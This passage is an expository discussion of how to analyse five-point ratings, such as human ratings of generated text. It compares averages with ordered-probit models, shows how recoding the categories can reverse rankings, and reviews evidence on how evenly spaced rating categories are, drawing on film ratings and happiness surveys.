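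They also warned that someone who works only with the codes has no reliable way to check for these problems. Comparing standard deviations would raise suspicion about C and D, whose codes have standard deviations of 0.54 and 1.19, but the ceiling also reduces the spread of the codes. A system with a latent mean of 7 and a latent standard deviation of 2 would have codes with a standard deviation of 0.53, almost the same as C's, because nearly nine in ten of its ratings would be "very good".

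Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several items, which defenders of Likert scales would suggest as a remedy, neither solves nor reduces the problem. If raters answer ten items about C and D, and every item has the thresholds used above, the expected average is still 4.48 for C and 4.13 for D.

Adding items with different thresholds can help. Suppose a second item asks whether a text is as good as a skilled professional's, and all four of its thresholds lie 2 higher on the latent scale. D leads on that item by 2.86 to 2.50, because the higher thresholds separate more of its best texts from one another. C and D tie at 3.49 when the two items are averaged. This improves on the first item alone but still hides D's higher latent mean. A researcher would also need to know the thresholds to choose such items deliberately.

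### Inversions in film ratings

C and D were constructed to produce an inversion, so they aren't evidence that inversions happen in real ratings. Liddell and Kruschke's data include one-to-five-star ratings of 36 films. An ordered-probit model fitted to all 36, with the outer thresholds fixed at 1.5 and 4.5, has inner thresholds at about 2.25 and 3.09. A four-star rating therefore covers almost twice as much of the latent scale as a two-star rating.

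*Ordinal Models* compares films 5 and 10 from this set. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, put film 10 ahead by 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.23. The ordered-probit model put film 10 behind by 0.20, with an interval from −0.31 to −0.09. The two standard analyses gave opposite results, and both intervals exclude zero. Welch's correction didn't prevent this because it adjusts the standard error of the difference and doesn't change the averages.

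The ratings of Film 5, *Miss Sloane*, look like an extreme version of D's. Of 1,201 ratings, 66% were five stars and 15% were one star, and the overall average was 4.07.

Such comparisons also switch from conventional to Bayesian statistics, which might explain the difference. Kruschke addressed this in a blog post, *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), about 30 films. He fitted metric and ordered-probit models that were both Bayesian and had the same structure, so that only the treatment of the stars differed. The two models still ranked the films quite differently, and in one pair they gave opposite orders. The ordered-probit model also matched the observed shares of each rating much more closely than the metric model, which fits a bell curve directly to the numbers 1 to 5.

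The better fit is good evidence that the metric model misdescribes the ratings, but weaker evidence that the latent means give the right ranking. *Miss Sloane*'s one-star and five-star shares alone imply a latent mean of about 6.5 and a standard deviation of nearly 5. That mean is far above the last threshold, where every impression is recorded as five stars. The estimate depends on the assumption that a single normal curve continues beyond the top of the scale. The ratings might instead come from two groups of viewers, one that loved the film and one that hated it, and the mean of a single curve would then describe neither group.

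The same problem can arise without two groups. Suppose one system has a latent mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a latent mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The first gets "very good" for 84% of its texts and the second for 77%. The first also has a larger share of ratings above each of the lower boundaries. One system has first-order dominance over another, as here, if its share of ratings above the boundary is at least as large at every category boundary and larger at one or more. Every coding that keeps the categories in order would put the first system ahead, yet the ordered-probit model ranks the second higher. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang have objected more generally that a ranking by latent means also depends on an assumption about the shape of the latent distribution.

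We also don't know how often inversions occur. Vuorre admits that he "cherry-picked" films 5 and 10 and that nobody knows how often metric and ordinal models disagree in practice. People choose whether to rate films online, and those with strong feelings are probably more likely to do so. Researchers who evaluate generated text normally assign the texts to raters, so ratings as polarized as those of *Miss Sloane* may be less common in their data.

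### What the robustness studies tested

Defenders of metric tests cite older evidence. Norman's 2010 defence of parametric tests drew on studies going back to the 1930s to answer reviewers who often complain that the sample is too small, that the data are not normal, or that Likert data are ordinal. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* reports his conclusion that these tests are generally more robust than nonparametric tests, which use ranks. It adds that other experts are more cautious and accept parametric tests if each group has at least five to ten observations and the data are close to normal.

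The study that most closely matches five-point ratings of text is de Winter and Dodou's (2010) simulation in *Five-Point Likert Items*. They defined 14 distributions over five categories, including some with most answers at one end, some with a peak in the middle, and some with peaks at both ends. They drew samples from pairs of these distributions, 10,000 times for each combination, and compared the t-test with the Mann-Whitney test, which replaces the ratings with ranks. The two groups had either 10, 30 or 200 ratings each, or unequal sizes of 5 and 20 or 10 and 100.

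To measure false positives, de Winter and Dodou drew both samples from the same distribution. A test at the 5% level should then give a significant result in about 5% of cases. The t-test and the Mann-Whitney test both stayed close to that figure. Their highest rates were 7.4% and 7.7%, respectively, with samples of 5 and 20 from a distribution in which 90% of answers were in the top category.

The two tests also detected differences about equally often in most comparisons, but there were large exceptions in both directions. The table gives two of them, with 200 ratings in each group. Each distribution lists the percentages of ratings in categories 1 to 5.

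| First distribution | Second distribution | Differences missed by the t-test | Differences missed by the Mann-Whitney test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 15, 5, 15, 25, 40 | 1, 4, 50, 30, 15 | 71% | 9% |
| 45, 5, 0, 5, 45 | 5, 10, 20, 45, 20 | 1% | 55% |

In the first row, the averages, 3.70 and 3.54, are only 0.16 apart, while the ranks differ more clearly. In the second row, the averages are 0.65 apart, and replacing the codes with ranks shrinks the difference. The t-test compares averages and the Mann-Whitney test compares average ranks, so neither can be expected to do better in every case. De Winter and Dodou also chose the 14 distributions themselves. They note that an earlier study of skewed seven-point ratings from real patients found the Mann-Whitney test superior in nearly every case.

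These results support using the t-test to test whether two sets of ratings come from the same distribution. They don't contradict Liddell and Kruschke, who found false positives when the latent means were equal but the spreads differed. De Winter and Dodou looked for false positives only where the two distributions were identical, and they cite work by Donald Zimmerman in which false-positive rates departed strongly from 5% when groups had equal means but unequal variances and sizes.

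The designs differ just as much in how they treat inversions. De Winter and Dodou counted a test as successful whenever it detected a difference between two distributions, regardless of which had the higher mean. If C and D had been among their distributions, a t-test that found C significantly better would have counted as a success because the ratings do differ, even though D has the higher latent quality.

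A Mann-Whitney test, which uses ranks instead of means, also tends to favour C. If a researcher draws one rating of C and one of D at random, C's is higher in 35% of cases, D's is higher in 28%, and they are equal in the remaining 37%. On the latent scale, D's text is better in 56% of such pairs, but in many of these both texts receive a 5, so their ratings tie.

### When an average keeps the right order

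If two systems have the same spread and thresholds, the one with the higher latent mean has a larger share of ratings above every boundary, so its average must also be higher. The ceiling may shrink its lead, as it did for the summaries that gained 0.19 instead of 0.3, but can't reverse it. A metric test then gives the correct direction for the difference and, on de Winter and Dodou's evidence, has a false-positive rate close to the intended one. Norman's confidence is justified for data like these. Liddell and Kruschke's warning applies when the spreads differ, especially near either end of the scale.

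In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (*Collabra: Psychology*, 2022), Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues offer a way to find out which situation a researcher is in. They argue that whether the two distributions can be put in order matters more than the choice between parametric and nonparametric tests. The paper sometimes appears alongside the robustness literature, but it does not test whether the t-test is robust.

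Their main illustration compares 100 imaginary Marines with 100 imaginary students who rate how often they feel sad, from "never" to "always". In one version, the students' answers are higher across the whole scale. In the other, 40% of the Marines are never sad, compared with 5% of the students, but 30% of the Marines are always sad, compared with 20% of the students. Coded from 1 to 5, the answers in this second version average 3.62 for the students and 2.75 for the Marines. A test would indicate that the students are sadder, but would not reveal the large group of Marines who are always sad.

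Schnuerch and colleagues compare four models of how two sets of ratings might be related:

- In the null model, the two distributions are identical.
- In the constant-shift model, all the thresholds move by the same amount, which is equivalent to an ordered-probit model with equal spreads and different means.
- In the dominance model, the thresholds may move by different amounts, but all in the same direction.
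- In the unconstrained model, some thresholds may move up and others down.

They measure the support for each model with Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predicted the data. If the shift or dominance model has the most support, the averages differ in the same direction as the whole distributions. If the unconstrained model has the most support, the averages suggest an order that the whole distributions don't have.

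Their clearest example from real data is a March 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which more than 11,000 Americans rated the responses of Donald Trump and their state officials to Covid-19. Trump received more ratings of "excellent" than the state officials, 24% against 21%, but also far more of "poor", 32% against 8%. With codes from 1 for "poor" to 4 for "excellent", the averages are 2.4 for Trump and 2.8 for the officials. The data overwhelmingly supported the unconstrained model, and Schnuerch and colleagues concluded that it made little sense to ask whether people in general rated Trump or the officials higher.

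Separating the respondents by party resolved the question. Among Republicans, Trump's ratings dominated those of the state officials, and among Democrats the officials' ratings dominated his. In both groups, the data favoured the dominance model over the unconstrained one by about 7 to 1. Ratings of text could hide a similar split. A system might write excellent short answers and poor long ones, or please general readers and annoy specialists. The wide spread of its ratings would then be a reason to report the groups separately.

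The result also depends on the amount of data. When Schnuerch and colleagues divided the Pew counts by ten, the evidence for the unconstrained model over the dominance model fell to about 8 to 1. A typical comparison of text generators has far fewer ratings than that, which may be too few to distinguish a crossing from a simple shift.

C has 98% of its ratings above "fair" and D has 74%, but D has 56% above "good" and C has 50%. The order of the two systems changes with the boundary, which a constant shift can't produce. The order of A and B also changes. All of A's ratings are above "very poor", compared with 90% of B's, but B has three times as many "very good" ratings.

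## How evenly spaced the categories are

Researchers have tested whether rating categories are equally spaced by asking people to place the labels on a line, estimating the thresholds between categories from real ratings, and comparing ratings with physical measurements such as length or weight. Most of the evidence concerns happiness, pictures, sound or people's own height rather than text.

### Where people place the labels

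The simplest test of spacing is to draw a line from the worst imaginable quality to the best and ask people to mark where each word belongs. Jones and McManus (1986), in *Graphic Scaling of Qualitative Terms*, did this for the words on picture and sound quality scales, with participants in five areas of the United States and, using Italian words, in Rome. The words meant nearly the same thing in every location. Jones and McManus still concluded that the scales were ordinal and that researchers who care about the distances between categories should use another kind of scale.

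Del Pin and Amirshahi (2022), in *Subjective Quality Evaluation*, replot some of these data, in which 37 people placed 15 terms. The standard five-point scale for images uses "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". "Poor" was only a small step above "bad", while "excellent" was a large step above "good". One observer in Del Pin and Amirshahi's own experiment also found it hard to choose between "bad" and "poor".

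*Rating the Rating Scales*, a review in a marketing journal, cites a 1968 study by Myers and Warner in which housewives placed words on a 21-point scale. "Excellent" averaged 19.40, just below "superb" at 19.80. "Fair" averaged 9.52, a little below the midpoint of 11 and close to "neutral" and "so-so".

The economist Bernard van Praag ran two experiments with a milder top label, "very good". In one, people gave each label a number from 1 to 1,000, and in the other they drew a line whose length matched the label. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) convert both sets of answers to a range from 0 to 1.

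| Label | Average position (numbers) | Step from the label below | Average position (lines) | Step from the label below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very bad | 0.089 | | 0.073 | |
| Bad | 0.201 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.107 |
| Not bad, not good | 0.472 | 0.271 | 0.401 | 0.221 |
| Good | 0.668 | 0.196 | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Very good | 0.866 | 0.198 | 0.823 | 0.225 |

Kaiser and Vendrik call this roughly linear, which is fair for the upper three steps, but the lowest step is only about half the size of the others. With 361 participants, the margin of error on each position is about 0.01, so chance can't explain the difference. Van Praag thought people might be leaving room on the line for the more positive labels.

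*Selecting Response Anchors With Equal Intervals for Summated Rating Scales* (Casper, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) measured the labels that organizational researchers use most often for agreement, similarity, frequency, amount and judgement. For each label, it reports the average position, the standard deviation and how far the distribution overlaps with those of other labels. Because of this overlap, one person's "good" can be as high as another's "very good", even though the two labels have different averages. Casper's earlier dissertation, *Constructing Equal Distance Response Anchors* (2013), found that "sometimes" and "occasionally" were at practically the same point, although questionnaires often offer both.

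Casper and colleagues also found that correlations were consistently weaker when a question used unevenly spaced labels instead of evenly spaced ones. One likely reason is that respondents who see no difference between two labels choose between them almost at random, so their answers get different codes even when their opinions are the same. In a text-generation study, uneven labels could make an automatic metric seem to agree less well with human judgement than it does.

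Label placement shows what words mean to people who consider them in isolation, but people may use the words differently when rating. *On the Use of Graphic Scales in Modern Listening Tests* notes that the labels on a standard sound quality scale are particularly uneven in meaning, yet people in three listening tests used such scales almost linearly. They may have ignored the words and judged by position. Raters of text could do the same if the form shows five evenly spaced buttons in a row.

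### Thresholds estimated from ratings

A researcher can also use the ratings themselves to test whether the categories are evenly spaced. The researcher fits the ordered-probit model twice, once with free thresholds and once with equally spaced thresholds, and checks which version better predicts ratings left out of the fit.

Del Pin and Amirshahi compared a model with free thresholds to one with equally spaced thresholds, using five-point ratings of images from one laboratory experiment with 24 observers and two online experiments with 40 and 31. The model with free thresholds predicted better by about five standard errors, and they required at least two to prefer the more complicated model. The equally spaced model predicted too many ratings of 3 and 5 and too few of 2 and 4.

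Five standard errors is strong evidence that the equally spaced model is wrong, but it doesn't measure how uneven the categories are. With enough ratings, even a tiny departure from equal spacing would reach five standard errors.

The estimated distances also depend on the assumed distribution of latent quality. Suppose the five categories receive 7%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 7% of the ratings. A normal curve and an even spread can both reproduce these ratings exactly, but they give the categories different widths. If latent quality follows a normal curve, the thresholds lie at −1.48, −0.50, 0.50 and 1.48 standard deviations, so the three middle categories are almost equally wide. If it is spread evenly from the worst text to the best, the thresholds lie 7%, 31%, 69% and 93% of the way up, so "fair" covers 38% of the range, while "poor" and "good" cover 24% each.

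Kaiser and Vendrik point out that the latent scale can be stretched in any way that preserves order without changing how well the model fits. For example, if the thresholds are 1 apart, replacing each latent value *x* with e*ˣ* makes each gap between thresholds about 2.7 times the one before. In their words, "nothing in the data tells us which scale is most appropriate". Ratings of several systems or images narrow the choice of scale only if the researcher assumes that latent quality has a particular distribution, such as a normal one, for each system or image.

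The image ratings may have a shortage of 3s because observers treated "fair" as a narrow category, or because the experiments included many clearly good and clearly bad images and few in between. A model that doesn't allow for differences between images would make "fair" look narrow even if the mix of images caused the shortage.

Measuring the shape avoids having to assume it. Kaiser and Vendrik describe a 2012 analysis by Studer of Dutch respondents who reported their happiness twice, once on a continuous slider and once on a scale with ten options. Studer looked for the cutoffs on the slider that would reproduce the share of answers in each of the ten categories. For example, if 5% of people chose the lowest two categories, the second cutoff would be the slider position with 5% of people below it. The resulting categories varied in width but didn't steadily widen or narrow along the scale.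 Most were between 0.4 and 1.8 times as wide as the category below. The exceptions were at the bottom of the scale, where very few people answered. This method still assumes that people use the slider evenly.

None of these researchers compared freely estimated thresholds with equally spaced ones on ratings of text. Anyone with a published set of individual text ratings could do so, although the result would again depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of latent quality.

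### Ratings of things that can be measured

Researchers can measure height, so they can check directly how evenly people rate it. In a 2008 study by Andrew Oswald, people marked how tall they were for their gender on a line from "very short" to "very tall", with ten evenly spaced dashes as a guide, and Oswald compared the marks with their measured heights. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, reports that the two had a correlation of 0.8 and an effectively linear relationship. Kaiser and Vendrik add that the relationship curved slightly, though too little to matter, and that people may rate other quantities less evenly than height.

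Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) extended this test in the June 2026 version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. People rated their height and weight from 0 to 10 and then reported the actual figures. For height, the gap between 6 and 7 is the average height of those who answered 7 minus the average height of those who answered 6, and so on along the scale.

Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how uneven the gaps between categories are with an index from 0 to 1. They divide each gap by the total range, take the standard deviation of the results, and divide it by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of categories. The index is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when one gap takes up the whole range. For example, the codes 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have gaps of 2, 1, 1 and 1, or 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 of the range. Their standard deviation is 0.087 and the largest possible is 0.433, so the index is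 0.20.

For height, the index was 0.14 in both surveys, which had 1,147 and 976 respondents. For weight, it was 0.17 and 0.24. Some of this unevenness may be noise, because few people put themselves at the ends of the scale, which makes the average heights there uncertain. Applying these figures to happiness also assumes that a person uses rating scales in much the same way whatever the topic. Applying them to naturalness requires a further step, because naturalness has no objective measure.

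Kaiser and Lepinteur also asked people directly how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. In April 2026, 1,127 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then moved a slider for each number until the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started at random positions, and respondents had to spend at least a minute on the task. Among the 883 who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average index was 0.17 after corrections for low effort and for people who had meant to make the gaps equal. About 36% said they wanted perfectly equal gaps, another third or so had an index below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5.

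These results rule out exactly equal spacing, though most people came fairly close to it. That closeness is less impressive when compared with random placement, since sliders left where they started would have an average index of about 0.3.

### Why a rater might space the categories evenly

Plant argues that respondents have good reason to use a scale linearly. They usually want the researcher to understand them, but they can't ask how others are using the scale. They therefore need what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a choice that people expect one another to make without discussing it. When Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.

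Plant thinks the focal point for a rating scale, the interpretation people would expect others to choose, is equal steps between the realistic extremes, because people know such scales from height, weight and length. A respondent whose steps got larger towards the top could not expect anyone to guess by how much. Plant says this account shows what it would be rational to do but doesn't prove that people do it.

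He also cites a study by Krueger and Schkade, who measured people's mood twice, a week apart. The two answers differed by about the same amount at every level of mood. If the steps near the top stood for much larger amounts of happiness than those lower down, the happiest people's answers should change less. This supports equal steps only if happy and unhappy people's actual moods vary by the same amount.

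Kaiser and Vendrik summarize an older argument by van Praag, in which raters use the categories to convey information. If all levels of quality are equally common, a rater who wants a researcher to recover each impression as accurately as possible should divide the scale into equal intervals. But generated texts are often unevenly distributed across levels of quality. If most are fairly good, the same rater should use narrow categories near the top, to separate the many texts there, and a wide one at the bottom.

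Plant's argument works best for numbered categories. When the categories have names, the ordinary meaning of the words gives a cooperative rater another focal point. Someone who calls a text "poor" and not "very poor" expects the researcher to understand those words as other people do. Van Praag's participants put the two lowest labels close together. Plant expects his reasoning to extend to restaurant ratings from 1 to 5, but he was mainly defending scales from 0 to 10.

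### Labels, number of categories and numerals

Labels that look symmetrical need not be evenly spaced. *Translation Symmetry and Familiarity of End-Point Anchor Points in Likert Scales* (Šulc, Erčulj and Mihelič, 2025) describes two sets of labels from a study by Casper and colleagues. Respondents saw the symmetrical set "disagree", "moderately disagree", "neutral", "moderately agree" and "agree" as less evenly spaced than the asymmetrical set "disagree", "somewhat disagree", "neither agree nor disagree", "moderately agree" and "very much agree".

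The number of labelled categories also affects how evenly spaced they seem. Šulc and colleagues cite an experiment by Lantz on five-point scales, in which people saw larger distances near the ends when only the end points had labels, and larger distances in the middle when all five categories did. Two text-generation studies that both number their categories from 1 to 5 could therefore get different spacing if they label different categories.

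Translating a label can also change how often people choose it. Šulc and colleagues randomly assigned 532 Slovenian smartphone users to a literal translation of "strongly agree" or a more natural phrase meaning "completely agree", and respondents chose the natural phrase more often. If a study rates text in several languages, its top category may therefore not cover the same range in each.

More categories don't guarantee more even spacing. According to Šulc and colleagues, Wakita and colleagues found in 2012 that categories were less evenly spaced on a seven-point scale than on scales with four or five points. Very short scales may also be uneven. Kaiser and Vendrik used the share of answers in each category to match a three-category American happiness question with a ten-point question on life satisfaction. On the ten-point scale, "not too happy" corresponded to an average of 4.14, "pretty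 happy" to 7.30 and "very happy" to 9.28, so the upper step was about six tenths as large as the lower one. A similar comparison for a four-category question in Europe gave roughly equal steps. On this evidence, five categories are not an obviously bad choice.

There is only weak direct evidence that printing numerals beside the labels encourages equal spacing. Doe, Landrum and colleagues (2023), in *Likert Items*, had 192 students answer 32 questions about moral disengagement by marking a line with seven labels, some with numerals and some without. The numerals made no significant difference to the average answers in this experiment or in a second one with 148 participants.

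Doe and colleagues concluded that people imagine numbers even when none are printed, but their results would look the same if people ignored printed numbers. The experiments also compared average answers rather than the distances between categories, and the first had eight groups of about 24 students each, too few to detect a small effect. Numerals may still help, but printing them doesn't replace checking the spacing.

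### How large the departures are

The table lists the estimates that Kaiser and Lepinteur report for scales from 0 to 10. The last row shows their index calculated from van Praag's average positions for five verbal labels.

| What people judged | How researchers estimated the gaps | Index |
|---|---|---:|
| Life satisfaction | A slider for each number | 0.17 |
| Life satisfaction | Respondents stated the size of each gap | 0.12 |
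| Life satisfaction | Answers with and without an instruction to use equal steps | 0.12 |
| Height | Actual heights in each category | 0.14 |
| Weight | Actual weights in each category | 0.17 and 0.24 |
| "Very bad" to "very good" | Positions as line lengths and as numbers | 0.15 and 0.17 |

The methods rest on different assumptions but give similar estimates. The estimates are not interchangeable, because the slider figure averages an index calculated separately for each person and so includes unevenness that differs between people. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that most of this unevenness was idiosyncratic. It was only slightly associated with education and ethnicity, and people did not generally stretch the same part of the scale. Such individual differences tend to cancel when a researcher averages ratings from many people.

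Van Praag's figures are averages over 361 people, so people tend to place the two lowest labels close together. For a text-generation study with labels from "very poor" to "very good", it is therefore reasonable to guess that most gaps are similar in size and the lowest is about half as large. If the top label is "excellent", the highest gap may be larger than the others.

The direction of the unevenness matters as much as its size. The codes 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which made the invented systems A and B tie, have an index of 0.20, not much higher than the index for van Praag's labels. But these codes make the lowest gap too large, whereas his participants made it too small. The results of his number experiment, rescaled to run from 1 to 5, give the codes 1, 1.58, 2.97, 3.98 and 5. These codes increase B's lead over A from 0.10 to 0.13, and the codes from the line experiment increase it to 0.18.

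## When a different coding reverses a ranking

Lowering the code for "very poor" from 1 to −1 put the invented generator A ahead of B, while squaring the codes left B ahead. Both results follow from a short formula, which also gives the codings that would reverse the order of any two systems.

### One gap for each boundary

The codes for the five categories have four gaps between them, from g₁ (between "very poor" and "poor") to g₄ (between "good" and "very good"). Each category's code equals the code for "very poor" plus all the gaps below that category. For example, the code for "fair" is the code for "very poor" plus g₁ and g₂.

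Every rating above "very poor" therefore adds g₁ to the total, every rating above "poor" adds g₂, and so on. If S₁ to S₄ are the shares of a system's ratings above the four boundaries, then:

system average = lowest code + g₁S₁ + g₂S₂ + g₃S₃ + g₄S₄

For A with codes 1 to 5, this gives 1 + 1.00 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 3.6, as before. When we subtract one system's average from another's, the lowest code cancels, leaving only the gaps between codes and the differences between the shares.

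| Boundary | A's ratings above it | B's ratings above it | A minus B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above "very poor" | 100% | 90% | +10 points |
| Above "poor" | 90% | 85% | +5 points |
| Above "fair" | 60% | 65% | −5 points |
| Above "good" | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

A's average minus B's is therefore:

0.10g₁ + 0.05g₂ − 0.05g₃ − 0.20g₄

With four gaps of 1, this is −0.10, so B leads. Coding "very poor" as −1 makes g₁ equal to 3 and changes the result to +0.10, which reverses the ranking. Squaring the codes gives gaps of 3, 5, 7 and 9. B stays ahead because the largest gap is at the boundary where B is strongest.

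If the two middle gaps are equal, their effects cancel, and A leads whenever g₁ is more than twice g₄, because B's advantage at the top boundary is twice A's advantage at the bottom one. Either stretching the bottom gap or shrinking the top one can therefore put A ahead. With the codes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5, the two systems tie.

Kaiser and Vendrik derived the same formula for surveys of happiness, and a version for regressions. The researcher replaces the 1-to-5 rating with four yes-or-no variables, one for each boundary, and runs the same regression on each. The effect on the average is the sum of the four effects, each multiplied by the gap at its boundary. In a text-generation study, the regression could adjust for the prompt or the length of the text.

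### Rankings that no coding can reverse

A coding that preserves the order of the categories can have gaps of any positive size. If one system has first-order dominance over another, none of the differences in the formula favours the other system and at least one favours the dominant one, so the dominant system has the higher average whatever the gaps are.

If one system has the larger share of ratings above one boundary and the other has the larger share above another, a large enough gap between the codes at either boundary gives the higher average to the system that leads there. The ranking therefore stays the same under every order-preserving coding exactly when one system dominates the other.

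The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether this condition holds. Suppose a generator E receives no "very poor" ratings, 10 "poor", 25 "fair", 55 "good" and 10 "very good". Its only differences from A are five more "good" ratings and five fewer "fair" ones, so its average is 3.65, which is 0.05 above A's. The difference between their averages is 0.05g₃, which is positive under every coding. B's lead over A is twice as large, but a recoding can reverse it.

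### How uneven the gaps would have to be

A coding that reverses a ranking is a concern only if someone could reasonably use it. For A to lead B, the step from "very poor" to "poor" would have to be more than twice the step from "good" to "very good", assuming the middle steps are equal. In van Praag's experiments, the lowest step was only about half as large as the highest, so the measurements do not support a coding that puts A first.

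An organization's priorities might support a different coding. For example, a hospital that keeps the middle gaps equal should prefer A if it values the step from 1 to 2 more than twice as much as the step from 4 to 5.

Many different codings can reverse a ranking, and Kaiser and Lepinteur show how to find the one closest to equal spacing. They measure closeness with their index of unevenness. For five categories, their result simplifies to:

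smallest index = |m| / (√3 × s)

Here m is the mean of the four differences between the shares, and s is their standard deviation, calculated with a divisor of four. For A and B, m is −0.025 and s is 0.115, so the index is 0.13. The formula for the gaps gives 1.24, 1.14, 0.95 and 0.67, so the codes are 1, 2.24, 3.38, 4.33 and 5. A and B tie under these codes, and moving the codes any further in the same direction puts A ahead.

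An index of 0.13 is small. The averages in Kaiser and Lepinteur's slider experiment were higher, about 0.15 to 0.20, so people ordinarily use scales unevenly enough to reverse this ranking. But the unevenness must also fall between the right categories. With van Praag's labels, which are uneven enough, B has the higher average.

Kaiser and Lepinteur designed the index to count the same distortion equally anywhere on the scale, because they had no reliable evidence of a common pattern. In the July 2025 version of their paper, they report that one method implied wider steps at the bottom of a 0-to-10 scale, while height ratings implied wider steps at the top. There is some evidence about direction for verbal labels, and an evaluator should use it together with the index.

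A limit of 0.20 may also be too low for five categories, because the same smooth curve produces a higher index on a scale with fewer points. For example, squaring evenly spaced values that start at 0 gives an index of 0.19 on an eleven-point scale and 0.32 on a five-point one. A five-point ranking that reverses at 0.25 is therefore not necessarily safe.

### The dispute over happiness surveys

Economists worked out most of these results while arguing about whether surveys can show that one group is happier than another. Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, objected to the common practice of comparing average answers. Like Stevens, they allowed any recoding of ordinal answers that keeps their order. They derived conditions under which recoding can change the sign of a result and showed that such reversals occur in real data.

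Kaiser and Vendrik accept the basic point but think one of these conditions is too strict. Schröder and Yitzhaki held that a ranking of two groups is safe only if one group's underlying happiness dominates the other's. Kaiser and Vendrik argue that dominance in the reported categories is enough, because a report changes only when happiness crosses a threshold. They also criticize the codings used to produce the reversals as irregular and ad hoc.

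#### Bond and Lang's stronger objection

Bond and Lang (2014) went further in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*. They argued that researchers can almost never rank two groups by average happiness from a few ordered categories, even with an ordinal model, because happiness has no natural unit.

In one of their examples, two groups answer a three-category question. In one group, 20% are very happy, 25% pretty happy and 55% not too happy. In the other, the figures are 15%, 30% and 55%. The first group dominates, so every coding gives it the higher average. Yet if happiness follows a normal curve in each group, with thresholds at 0 and 1, the first group's latent mean is −0.18 and the second's is −0.14. The first group has more people at the top and fewer in the middle, which implies a wider curve. Because more than half of the group is below the lower threshold, widening the curve pulls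 its mean down.

The proof covers latent distributions that have the same shape but may differ in centre and spread. If the spreads are equal, one cumulative curve is a shifted copy of the other, and the group with the higher mean dominates. If the spreads differ, the curves cross once, so one group has more people at the low extreme and the other has more just above it. Stretching the latent scale far enough on the appropriate side of the crossing then reverses the ranking of the means without changing the answers the model predicts. In large samples, two estimated spreads are almost never identical, so this reversal is nearly always possible.

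A small stretch of the latent scale can be enough to reverse a ranking. The invented systems C and D have latent means of 4.5 and 4.8 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The ordered-probit model put D ahead, but the cumulative latent distributions cross at 4.4, so stretching the scale below that point can put C ahead.

Bond and Lang use exponential transformations, which make each step on the latent scale larger or smaller than the one below by a constant factor. For two normal distributions, the means tie when the absolute value of the factor's logarithm equals twice the difference in means divided by the difference in variances. For C and D, this is 0.6/3.75, or 0.16, so the means tie when each step is about 0.85 times the one below. If the steps shrink faster than this towards the top, C has the higher latent mean. So D's advantage depends on the latent steps being close to equal, just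 as an average depends on the codes.

#### Kaiser and Vendrik's reply

Kaiser and Vendrik attribute the disagreement to how each method treats people in the same category. Recoding treats everyone who gives the same answer as having the same average happiness, whichever group they belong to. Bond and Lang let average happiness within a category differ between groups. Their normal curves also have no upper or lower limit, so the usually less happy group always does better in some extreme tail.

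When all the boundary shares favour the same group, nobody has observed such a tail, and Kaiser and Vendrik call a reversal that relies on it "highly speculative". They add that human biology probably puts limits on real happiness, though they admit that introspection doesn't settle this.

This answers the three-category example well, but it doesn't support ranking D above C. D is ahead only at the top boundary, so the ratings don't consistently favor either one. For D to have the higher average, the gap between the top two categories would have to be about seven times as large as each of the others.

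Later evidence on variation within categories mostly favours Kaiser and Vendrik. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to give their exact level within the category they had chosen. Regressions on the coarse and fine answers gave nearly identical results. Across 42 estimates from three other data sets, they found evidence of a misleading difference within categories only twice. But most of these scales had about ten categories, and a five-point rating leaves more room for differences within a category, especially in "very good", where more than half of D's ratings fall.

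#### National income and happiness in the United States

Kaiser and Vendrik tested their approach on the Easterlin paradox, an example that Bond and Lang had also used. The paradox is the claim that economic growth has no long-term effect on average happiness. The data are answers to a three-category question asked in the United States from 1973 to 2006.

As national income per person rose, both extreme answers became less common. For each unit increase in the logarithm of income, the share of "very happy" answers fell by 5.4 percentage points and the share of "not too happy" answers fell by 2.5. If g₁ is the gap between "not too happy" and the middle answer, and g₂ is the gap between the middle answer and "very happy", the average changed by 0.0254g₁ − 0.0535g₂. With both gaps set to 1, average happiness fell by 0.028. It would have risen if the lower gap had been more than 2.11 times the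 upper one.

Such a ratio may be plausible, since Kaiser and Vendrik's comparison with a ten-point question put the lower gap at about 1.6 times the upper one. But no coding turns the fall into a statistically significant rise. The most favourable case is the limit in which "pretty happy" and "very happy" get the same code, where the effect is 0.025 (p = 0.13).

Bond and Lang did find a significant rise with their ordered-probit method. When Kaiser and Vendrik repeated this analysis with standard errors that allow for correlation between years, they needed an upper step about one hundredth the size of the lower one.

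The crossing disappeared when they added a time trend to the regression. Higher income then went with more "very happy" answers and fewer "not too happy" ones, so its effect on average happiness was positive under every coding. A reversible ranking may indicate that a comparison mixes different influences. In a text-generation study, for example, one system might have received harder prompts.

#### How often reversals are possible

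Kaiser and Vendrik also analysed 557,999 answers to a German life-satisfaction question with eleven categories. They estimated the effects of income, unemployment, marriage, children and disability, each in four regressions. Recoding could reverse 6 of the 20 estimates. Unemployment lowered satisfaction under every coding in all four regressions.

Most of the possible reversals needed extreme codings. To reverse one estimate for income, each gap between adjacent categories had to be 24 times the one below it. Only the reversal for children was plausible, and it needed each gap to be 1.14 times the one below. The estimate for children was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.012, so the direction of the effect was already unclear.

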